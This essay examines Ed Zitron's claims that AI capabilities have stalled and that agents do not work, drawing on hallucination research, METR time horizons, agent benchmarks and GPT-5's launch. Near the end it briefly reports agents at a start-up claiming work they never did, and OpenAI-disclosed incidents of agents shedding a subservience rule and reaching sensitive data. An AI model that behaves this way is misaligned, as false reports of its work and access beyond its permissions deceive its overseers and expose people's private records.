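# Ed Zitron's case that AI capabilities are oversold and agents do not work

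## Zitron's 2024 argument that language models had peaked, and his response to o1

Ed Zitron writes the technology newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and runs a public relations firm. Since early 2024 he has argued that the AI behind ChatGPT and its rivals is unreliable, has more or less stopped improving, and can't do the work its makers sell it for. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger who does not admire Zitron, calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. Zitron has no background in machine learning. In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), he described himself as "neither an engineer nor an economist", but someone who draws conclusions from public data and other people's reporting. In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he dates his interest in the subject to November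 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

Zitron's best-known argument is that AI companies spend far more than they earn, and that investors will eventually stop covering the difference. That argument relies on his view of the technology, since a product that kept getting more useful might eventually pay for itself.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. To write an answer, it picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. In pretraining, developers feed an LLM trillions of words, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions fit the text. In post-training, they turn the resulting "base model" into an assistant, largely by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks score well. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer.

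### The "peak" posts

In March 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* she wasn't sure which videos the company had used to train Sora, its video generator. When asked what Sora would be able to do, she mostly answered "eventually". Zitron built *Have We Reached Peak AI?* around that interview. He wrote that if you ask what AI can do today, instead of what it might do, the answer is "not that much, and not much more in the future". He raised the lack of a clear timeline for anything better only as a question, but he stated flatly that progress had "unquestionably slowed" and that the industry had three quarters to prove itself.

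Most of his evidence was commercial. Software companies were still waiting for AI revenue, and Amazon and Google were lowering their own salespeople's expectations. He also reasoned that if AI could really replace workers, plenty of unscrupulous firms would already be using it that way. This is weak evidence that language models had peaked, because ChatGPT was only sixteen months old and adoption could have been slow at that stage whether or not the technology was still improving.

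By July he was more certain, writing in *Pop Culture* that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked". He drew on a Goldman Sachs report in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu asked what it would mean to double AI's capabilities, and how that would make a customer service representative better at the job. Murati had also said that the models in OpenAI's labs weren't much ahead of the public ones. Zitron believed her and concluded that Altman had no secret to reveal in a few months that would prove Zitron wrong. In December, in *Godot Isn't Making it*, he wrote that generative AI's products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year".

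The word "products" matters because it makes Zitron's claim narrower than saying the models have stopped improving. He accepted in his July post on OpenAI that a new ChatGPT might be faster and more accurate. His complaint was that it still wouldn't do anything significantly different. But he doesn't consistently keep to the narrower claim. In the same December post where he complains about products, he also writes, "The models aren't going to get better."

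He had two technical reasons for the stronger claim: LLMs hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact, and developers were running out of text to train them on. His podcast episode *The AI Bubble Is Bursting* lists both among four "intractable problems", along with energy and computing power. Either problem could exist without the other; for example, a model with unlimited training data might still hallucinate.

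### Why language models hallucinate

Zitron argues that LLMs don't know anything and instead produce a best guess from training data. He considers the resulting falsehoods inherent to the design and says, "You simply cannot fix them." In September 2024, in *The Subprime AI Crisis*, he allowed that developers might reduce hallucinations but said eliminating them would take "new branches of mathematics".

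A year later, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presented a mathematical analysis that supports roughly half of what he claimed. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the problem being fixable. The paper begins with a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

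Their first result concerns pretraining. Suppose, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. Take the set V of plausible statements that are true and the set E of plausible statements that are false. Now use the base model as a lie detector: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and as false otherwise. Test this detector on an even mix of true training statements and random falsehoods, and call the share it misjudges err_iiv (for "is it valid"). If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, then

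err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. False answers far outnumber true ones (a person has one birthday, and the other 364 dates are wrong), so |V|/|E| is close to zero. δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of real text that falls there. Ordinary pretraining reduces δ, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by simple rescaling. When both terms are small, the rate at which a model generates falsehoods is at least about twice the rate at which it fails to recognize them.

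The detector accepts a falsehood only when the model gives it a probability above the threshold, so a model with many such falsehoods will output many of them. When the detector rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other low-probability statements, nearly all of which are false.

Whether a model makes such errors depends on the kind of fact. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong. This extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which Kalai and his coauthor Santosh Vempala posted before Zitron's first "peak" post.

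Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't remove the errors because the scoring of most benchmarks rewards guessing. These fixed sets of tasks, which developers use to compare models, usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than an abstention and sometimes scores better, so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that present guesses as confident answers. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

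*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing with less than 90% confidence lowers the expected score. Vempala (2025) presented the same idea in a talk of the same title, with a point for a correct answer, zero for uncertainty and a negative score for an error.

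This supports part of Zitron's case. A base model that predicts text well will state falsehoods, even if it is trained on cleaner data. Web search and step-by-step reasoning don't eliminate the problem, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

Zitron's claim that hallucinations are something developers "cannot fix" doesn't follow, though. Kalai and colleagues hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use, but it shows that hallucinations are avoidable in principle. They also cite earlier work in which researchers found signals inside models that predict whether an answer is correct. A developer can train a model to act on such signals, which weakens Zitron's inference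 from "these models are probabilistic" to "nothing can be done". And in programming, as Luu notes, software can rerun a model's code until its tests pass.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much abstaining helps in practice with figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 24% | 22% |
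| Wrong answer | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model was two points less accurate but made about two-thirds fewer errors, mostly because it declined to answer more often. That is a large change for anyone who has to rely on the output. But when it did answer, it got 26 questions wrong for every 22 it got right, so more than half its answers were false. These are small models on a hard test, so the ratio shouldn't be read as ChatGPT's everyday error rate. Still, Zitron's practical complaint, that businesses need high reliability and weren't getting it, holds up much better than his theoretical one.

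### The shortage of training data

Zitron's other reason was a shortage of training data, which he described in *Bubble Trouble* in April 2024. He cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that high-quality text might run out within two years. The researcher Pablo Villalobos had told the *Journal* that GPT-5 would need at least five times as much training data as GPT-4, and that only a tenth of Common Crawl, the most commonly used archive of web pages, was good enough to use. In July Zitron also cited a paper that found models need exponentially more data to keep improving steadily. He wrote that the shortage could halt AI development or dramatically slow it.

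Others reported similar concerns. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck' that could spell disaster*, reported a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers would exhaust public text between 2026 and 2032. In December, Jones (2024), in *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, put that point at around 2028 and described publishers blocking the programs that collect text for AI companies. Jones also quoted someone who doubted that anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

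Unlike the mainstream, Zitron thought nothing could replace human text as training data. He dismissed the obvious substitute, synthetic data (text that models produce), by pointing to "model collapse." Researchers had found that when they trained models on the output of other models, the new models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original material. Zakhar Shumaylov, one of those researchers, told Zitron he believed collapse was already happening. Zitron also asked why anyone would correct a model that gives wrong answers by feeding it more text from models with the same fault.

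It's a good question, but it applies only to synthetic data that nobody has checked. Zitron admitted in the same post that he was "conflating two problems", the AI-written junk that drifts into web archives and the data that companies generate on purpose, but he said the result was the same. The result is different if the company can tell good output from bad. Luu makes this reply using reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with an automatic check attached, such as programming problems with tests. The model makes many attempts, the check picks out the ones that work, and training makes attempts like those more likely. The check adds information the model didn't have, which the collapse experiments left out. Luu says he isn't a machine-learning specialist and still thought of several ways to generate useful data within minutes of hearing what an environment was. But the method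 needs a check, and no test suite can tell whether an essay is good or a business decision is wise.

The best evidence for Zitron's position came in late 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Orion, OpenAI's model in development, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all struggling to find fresh, high-quality human text. Zitron called this vindication, and he had a case on the narrow point that adding more text and computing power was improving models less than it used to. But he mistakenly treated that approach as the industry's only way forward, when OpenAI had released o1, a model built on another method, two months earlier.

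### o1

In July 2024, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Strawberry that aimed at "advanced reasoning". Zitron wrote that success was "very, very unlikely" and might need "entirely new branches of psychology and mathematics", though he allowed that he might not know everything about OpenAI's research. About six weeks later, on September 12, OpenAI released an early version of Strawberry as o1-preview.

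o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, an LLM that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI has kept the details to itself, but the outline is public. The company gave the model problems, let it write long chains of steps, and used reinforcement learning to make successful ways of working more likely. This speaks directly to the data shortage, because the model produces the worked solutions itself.

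OpenAI reported in its launch post that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the earlier model GPT-4o had averaged 12%. The full o1, which OpenAI released that December, averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Extra time helps because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes. Writing out steps lets it do more computation and keep partial results that it can reread and correct.

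Kalai and colleagues give letter counting as an example. LLMs receive words as chunks rather than individual letters, so "DEEPSEEK" arrives as something like D/EEP/SEE/K. When asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one.

In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, Zitron called o1 "a big, stupid magic trick", a kind of stunt he said he had predicted. His explanation of how it works has a significant error. He describes reinforcement learning as happening while o1 answers, with one part of the model rewarding or punishing the other at each step. The model receives rewards only during training. When a customer types a question, it writes a long text in a way it has already learned.

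He also noticed that OpenAI's examples came from mathematics and science, where someone can know the answer in advance. That's a fair observation about where the method works best, but it doesn't make o1's results a trick, because the model has to find the solution without the grader's answer key.

Zitron then tried o1 himself. When he asked which US states have an "A" in their names, it took eighteen seconds and listed 37, including Mississippi (the right number is 36). Its list of states with a "W" included North Carolina and North Dakota, and it counted two Rs in "strawberry". Zitron also collected failures that other people had found, in which o1 called a programming command that didn't exist, wrongly predicted the output of a multiplication program, and invented a piece in a chess game it went on to lose. He objected to the price, which was three to four times GPT-4o's, and to customers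 paying for reasoning text they couldn't see.

These failures were embarrassing for a model whose maker compared it to PhD students, and they show that o1 was unreliable. Zitron concluded from them that LLMs had ["effectively plateaued"](#), which doesn't follow.

To support that, he would have had to test earlier models on the same questions and find that they did just as well, but he didn't run that comparison.

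OpenAI's own evidence on hallucination was mixed. The system card for o1, the safety report released with the model, gave o1-preview a hallucination rate of 44% on SimpleQA, down from 61% for GPT-4o. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had heard reports of o1 hallucinating more than GPT-4o. Zitron cited this caveat and added that o1's detailed answers made people more inclined to trust it when it was wrong.

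Results from OpenAI's next models supported his argument better than his list of states had. In April 2025 OpenAI published results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. o1 had hallucinated on 16% of them, while its successor o3 did so on 33% and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones. That fits the account of guessing that Kalai and colleagues gave a few months later, but it also means that a model could get better at mathematics while getting worse at leaving out what it didn't know.

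Zitron also argued that scores were irrelevant. He wrote that nobody cared about "better" answers anymore and that people wanted the software to do something new. I think better answers and new abilities are hard to separate in practice, because a model that solves three in four competition problems can take on work that nobody would have given a predecessor that solved one in eight.

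## The 2025 claim that AI agents do not work

Much of the AI industry called 2025 the year of the agent. An agent is an LLM that software runs in a loop. The model selects an action, such as searching the web or running code, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished.

In August 2025, Zitron published a 16,000-word post on Where's Your Ed At called *How To Argue With An AI Booster* ("booster" is his word for people who promote AI beyond what he thinks it can do). "Agents don't work!" he wrote. "They don't work at all."

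Part of Zitron's argument is about what "agent" means. Max Woolf, a data scientist who writes about his experiments with LLMs, defines an agent as a workflow in which the model makes some of its own decisions, such as when to search the web. Zitron accepts this definition but says boosters now use the word for an autonomous AI that can do an entire job. He calls this a "mythical creature" and tells readers to ask anyone who believes in it to point to one. He adds that agents won't replace programmers because "probabilistic models are a horrible means of taking precise actions".

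Zitron was right that the meaning of "agent" had drifted. Fortune (2025) reported in March that muddled use of the word was confusing customers about what to expect. But whether his own claim holds also depends on the definition. "They don't work at all" was a fair description of 2025 if an agent is a worker who can do a whole job. Under Woolf's definition, the claim is far too strong, and the evidence Zitron cites contradicts it.

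The point about precision is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that needs last quarter's sales total can write a database query instead of predicting the digits. The database does the arithmetic exactly. Accuracy then depends on whether the model writes the right query, and researchers can measure how often it does.

### Salesforce's test of office agents

Zitron's main evidence came from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and markets agents. Quoting the news site The Register, he wrote that in Salesforce's own research, agents succeeded on about 58% of "single-step" tasks and 35% of "multi-step" ones. He added that most tasks are multi-step.

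In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) invented two companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and filled a working Salesforce system with about 84,000 made-up records. They wrote 19 kinds of task, with 100 questions of each kind per company. An agent might have to assign a support case to the right employee, check whether a price quote broke company policy, or work out from call transcripts why a sale had stalled. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and mostly required an exact match with the right answer.

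Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both of the numbers Zitron quoted. Its success rates were:

| Skill | Business customers, full information | Business customers, partial information | Consumers, full information | Consumers, partial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a workflow | 83.0% | 54.5% | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Checking against policy | 41.0% | 27.0% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| Finding and reading text | 34.7% | 20.7% | 36.2% | 19.8% |
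| Querying the database | 57.6% | 38.3% | 64.9% | 35.9% |
| Average | 54.1% | 35.1% | 58.3% | 30.0% |

The 58% is from the consumer company and the 35% from the business one. Measured within each company, the drop was 19 points at one and 28 at the other.

Huang and colleagues compared single-turn with multi-turn conversations, so "single-step" and "multi-step" are also the wrong labels. In a single-turn task the agent gets all the information at the start, but it may still need many steps. To assign a support case, for example, it has to find who has closed the most cases on the most similar issue, break ties by experience with the product, and break any remaining ties by workload. In the multi-turn version, another LLM plays the customer and reveals the details a little at a time, so the agent has to ask for what is missing. When Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations,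 they found nine in which the agent never collected everything it needed and only one in which the simulated customer was at fault.

The 35% mostly reflects how badly agents asked questions, and it doesn't measure how they did on longer chains of work. It still counts against the agents, because real customers often leave things out, and Zitron could fairly say that a lot of office work looks like the multi-turn version.

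Another result in the paper supports Zitron's case better than the one he cited. Huang and colleagues tested whether agents would refuse when simulated customers asked for information they shouldn't be given, such as other customers' order details. With ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of the time. With explicit instructions to refuse, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of single-turn requests, but its score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. A company couldn't safely let that agent deal with customers even if it answered every legitimate question correctly.

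The same data count against Zitron's view that models had stopped improving. On single-turn tasks at the business company, GPT-4o averaged 27% and o1, the reasoning model he had called a magic trick, averaged 48%, though both versions dated from the last two months of 2024. The newest models in the test came out in the spring of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the agents on sale in late 2026.

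### Compounding errors

Utkarsh Kanwat, a systems engineer who had built more than a dozen agent systems for real use, made a more careful argument against autonomous agents in *Why I'm Betting Against AI Agents in 2025 (Despite Building Them)*. TechSpot's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents* recounts his argument that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, an agent would complete a five-step task 77% of the time and a twenty-step task 36% of the time. Kanwat put the reliability that businesses need at 99.9% or more.

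Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the same point with an error rate of 1% per step over 5,000 steps. At that rate, the chance of a flawless run is less than one in a billion billion.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. Suppose instead that a check catches 90% of errors and the agent retries each caught step once. A step now succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, the check catches it and the retry works:

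0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.99275

Twenty such steps all succeed about 86% of the time, up from 36%. If the check catches only half the errors, the figure is 59%. More retries don't help much. Even if the agent retries until the check passes, a check that catches 90% of errors raises the success rate only to about 90%, because the check still misses some errors. With that check and a single retry, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of getting all of Hassabis's 5,000 steps right, which means long tasks need very good checks.

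Programming has unusually good checks on an agent's work. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests run the program to check that it does what it should. Both give results in seconds or minutes that don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work, and if a change goes wrong, the agent can restore the earlier version. Tests can miss errors, but an agent that emails a client the wrong discount gets no error message and can't take the email back.

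Asking the model to check itself is a much poorer substitute. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which models asked to reconsider their answers changed some correct ones to wrong ones. Kanwat's calculation also assumes that steps fail independently of one another, and the paper cites evidence against this. In models without step-by-step reasoning, earlier errors made later ones more likely, so pⁿ could even overestimate the chance of success. But the Chinese model Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn.

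Kanwat expected successful agents to be narrow tools that do the hard parts while people keep control of critical decisions. He described them as "extremely capable assistants with clear boundaries", and he never concluded that agents don't work.

### How long a task can agents finish?

If errors compounded without repair, agents would fail once tasks got long enough. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has tried to find out how long that is. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from a second's work to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

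They paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and used the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length, t (for some tasks they had to estimate it). They then ran each agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR calls this length the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

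GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes, and horizons doubled roughly every seven months over that period. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs, and their findings bear directly on the compounding argument. An early GPT-4 model got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. o1 was much better at noticing that something had gone wrong and trying something else, although it gave up too early in half of its failures.

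GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the month of Zitron's post. METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time that the horizon for an 80% chance of success was only 25 minutes. These figures are compatible with Zitron's complaint, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half of all two-hour assignments.

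METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also breaks down what "half the time" means for tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Compounding errors alone wouldn't produce that pattern, because tasks of similar length would then have similar odds of success. "Unreliable" therefore covers two different problems. Retrying is useless on a task the agent always fails, but a good check and another attempt may be enough on one it sometimes completes, provided a failed attempt does no harm.

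Horizons grew quickly after that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of its successor, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had recently forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026, and she already thought that far too conservative. She didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because METR had so few very long tasks that its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

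METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

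The agents did much worse when success depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This roughly fits the argument about checks. Automatic checks help an agent during a task, and developers also use them to train it, so agents get neither benefit on work without such checks.

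### What the time horizon leaves out

METR itself warns that a long time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a job. Its original tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on what Kwa and colleagues call "messier" tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information, though they found no sign that progress on these tasks was slower. METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that rate, a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

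Others have found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift any one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both look like a tenfold gain.

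Naam (2026) raises a more serious challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. He calculated that, for an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is even roughly right, a horizon of "a working week" does not correspond to a week of somebody's actual job.

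In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu repeats his view that METR's benchmark isn't meaningful and that people would do better to go on "vibes". But he thinks agents have obviously improved. He says that with minutes of his own time, agents built him a new engine for searching text patterns, with its own compiler, and adapted a popular search tool for his machine. He guesses that paying experts to do this before LLMs would have cost at least a million dollars. This is one programmer's anecdote, but it doesn't depend on METR's tasks or curve.

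### What programmers Zitron respects found

Zitron's August post exempts Woolf and Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the web framework Django, from his complaints about boosters. He wrote that both work with LLMs every day and that neither feels the need to harass people who don't. In 2026 both reported that coding agents, which edit and run software, had become much better.

Woolf had been skeptical of coding agents himself. In a long blog post in February 2026, he described using them to build a series of projects in Rust, a programming language with a notoriously strict compiler. He judged Claude Opus 4.5 and later models an order of magnitude better at coding than those from just months before, and was annoyed that he couldn't say so without sounding like a booster. His choice of Rust is relevant because Zitron's August post had quoted Thomas Ptacek, a software engineer who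 defends AI coding, suggesting that people who say LLMs can't code really mean that LLMs can't write Rust.

Willison also placed the change in late 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have crossed a line, making many harder programming problems feasible. To check an agent's work, he recommends having it write a test first, confirming that the test fails, and only then letting it write the code.

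Both men are expert programmers who chose their own projects and could recognize bad output. Their reports don't establish whether such tools save the average programmer time, and neither man handed an agent a whole job. The reports are still hard to reconcile with "they don't work at all", particularly since Zitron had singled out both men as knowledgeable.

### Agents without supervision

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something closer to the kind of agent Zitron calls mythical. In 2025 he founded HurumoAI, a start-up staffed almost entirely by agents with names, job titles, email accounts and phone numbers. By his account in *Wired* and on his podcast *Shell Game*, the agents kept claiming to have done work they had not done. His head of technology, for example, would report on user testing that had never happened. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more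 than 150 messages planning it and stopped only when they ran out of the credit he had paid for. He got better results by limiting how many times each agent could speak in a meeting, and after about three months the company had a working prototype.

The agents could easily do most of the individual tasks, such as writing code, sending email and holding a meeting. But nothing in the company checked their work the way a compiler checks a programmer's code. If an agent reported that user testing had gone well, only Ratliff could discover that no testing had happened.

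OpenAI's own records show that more capable agents can fail in more dangerous ways. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under the company's new disclosure framework, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the four disclosed in October involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI classed two new incidents as "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. The October disclosures brought the published total to 19 incidents, most from May or June.

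Nineteen cases can't give a failure rate unless we know how many times the agents ran, and there may be others that OpenAI hasn't found. The cases are good evidence against leaving an agent unsupervised with access to anything important, but poor evidence that agents can't do things, because getting into data they shouldn't reach is fairly difficult. Retrying doesn't help here either, since a second attempt can't undo a leak of medical records.

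## GPT-5, failed company pilots and the productivity studies

Zitron's case probably looked strongest in the summer of 2025. In July, METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many people who had expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 didn't get it. That month the business press also picked up a report that 95% of organizations were getting nothing from generative AI. A few weeks after GPT-5's release, Zitron wrote that agents "don't work at all".

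### GPT-5 and its router

In its system card, OpenAI describes GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a system with a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them for each request. The choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the tools needed and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behavior, including when they switch models by hand. Software developers who buy direct access to the models choose one themselves, without the router.

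The day after GPT-5 launched, Zitron wrote in *The Enshittification of Generative AI* that it felt like "the same old shit" OpenAI had been selling for a year or two. ("Enshittification" is the writer Cory Doctorow's word for how platforms attract users with a generous product and then make it worse.) He thought OpenAI's "unified system" sounded like two models, "and not necessarily new ones", and suspected the router was there to save money. Subscribers on the $20 plan had gone from six models to two, and he wrote that OpenAI was "likely putting you on the cheapest model whenever it can".

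Many users agreed with Zitron about the product. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that after a rocky launch, OpenAI repaired faulty routing, raised usage limits and brought back the older GPT-4o for some paying customers within days. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told her that every step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been a massive jump, but that GPT-5 was "not noticeably better".

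Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, explained that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question might get one of the best models available or one of the worst, sometimes within the same conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). On the Artificial Analysis index, GPT-5 ranked first at its highest reasoning setting and below the older GPT-4.1 at its lowest. Two people could therefore honestly disagree about whether it was any good.

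The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that people had mistaken a botched launch for a stall in AI progress. He agreed that OpenAI had overhyped the release and that GPT-5 was no great leap from o3. But the name led people to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, and OpenAI had already released much of the improvement between them in GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

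GPT-5 was less impressive against its rivals. The forecaster Peter Wildeford noted in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that it matched Google's and xAI's models on a test of PhD-level science questions, scored below xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and improved on advanced mathematics about as much as expected from the existing trend. So Zitron was roughly right if the comparison is with o3, which was four months old. But "a year or two" is much too long, because it goes back to before o1, which had already brought a large gain in mathematics.

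He was also right that GPT-5 was a bundle of models, which OpenAI had never hidden. But they weren't just old models under a new name. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 with reasoning outperformed o3 while writing 50–80% less text, and with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

GPT-5 probably used less computing power in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. This weakens the argument of critics who went further than Zitron's two posts and took GPT-5 as proof that training on ever more computing power had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new methods for training reasoning models. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance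 for $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI lacked the time and data to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

GPT-5 therefore doesn't show what a bigger training run would have achieved. GPT-4.5 is a better test of that, and it supports Zitron's case better. It was the model OpenAI had called Orion, and Zitron had treated its disappointing results as vindication in 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably first meant it to be GPT-5.

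### Did the router save OpenAI money?

Zitron's next post on the subject, *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, does not fit easily with his first. Citing an unnamed person at an infrastructure provider, he reported that the router could make ChatGPT more expensive to run, at times doubling the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) per request.

The explanation involves caching. OpenAI normally puts hidden instructions at the start of a ChatGPT conversation. Once a model has processed an opening passage, the company can store the intermediate results and reuse them in any conversation that opens the same way. According to Zitron, the router has to see the user's message before it can choose a model, so the hidden instructions now come after the message. Because conversations no longer open the same way, he says, ChatGPT has to process the instructions from scratch every time.

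It isn't clear why the order would have to change. A router could read the message separately and then pass it to a model whose own instructions still come first. Switching models halfway through a conversation does waste computation, because the new model has to process everything that came before, so some overhead is plausible. The claim of a doubling depends on one anonymous source.

Zitron reconciled the two posts by supposing that OpenAI had wanted to save money and failed. He was probably right about the motive. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI was short of chips and chose to "optimize for inference cost" (the cost of answering requests) rather than build another giant model.

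But the router didn't send people to the cheapest model whenever it could. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats figures Altman gave soon after the launch. Use of reasoning models, which cost more to run, had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers on the $20 plan. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest plan, and made the fast model their default. Only then did free users end up on the cheapest model, as Zitron had expected. A source told *Wired* that slow answers had been reducing daily use.

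### "95% of organizations are getting zero return"

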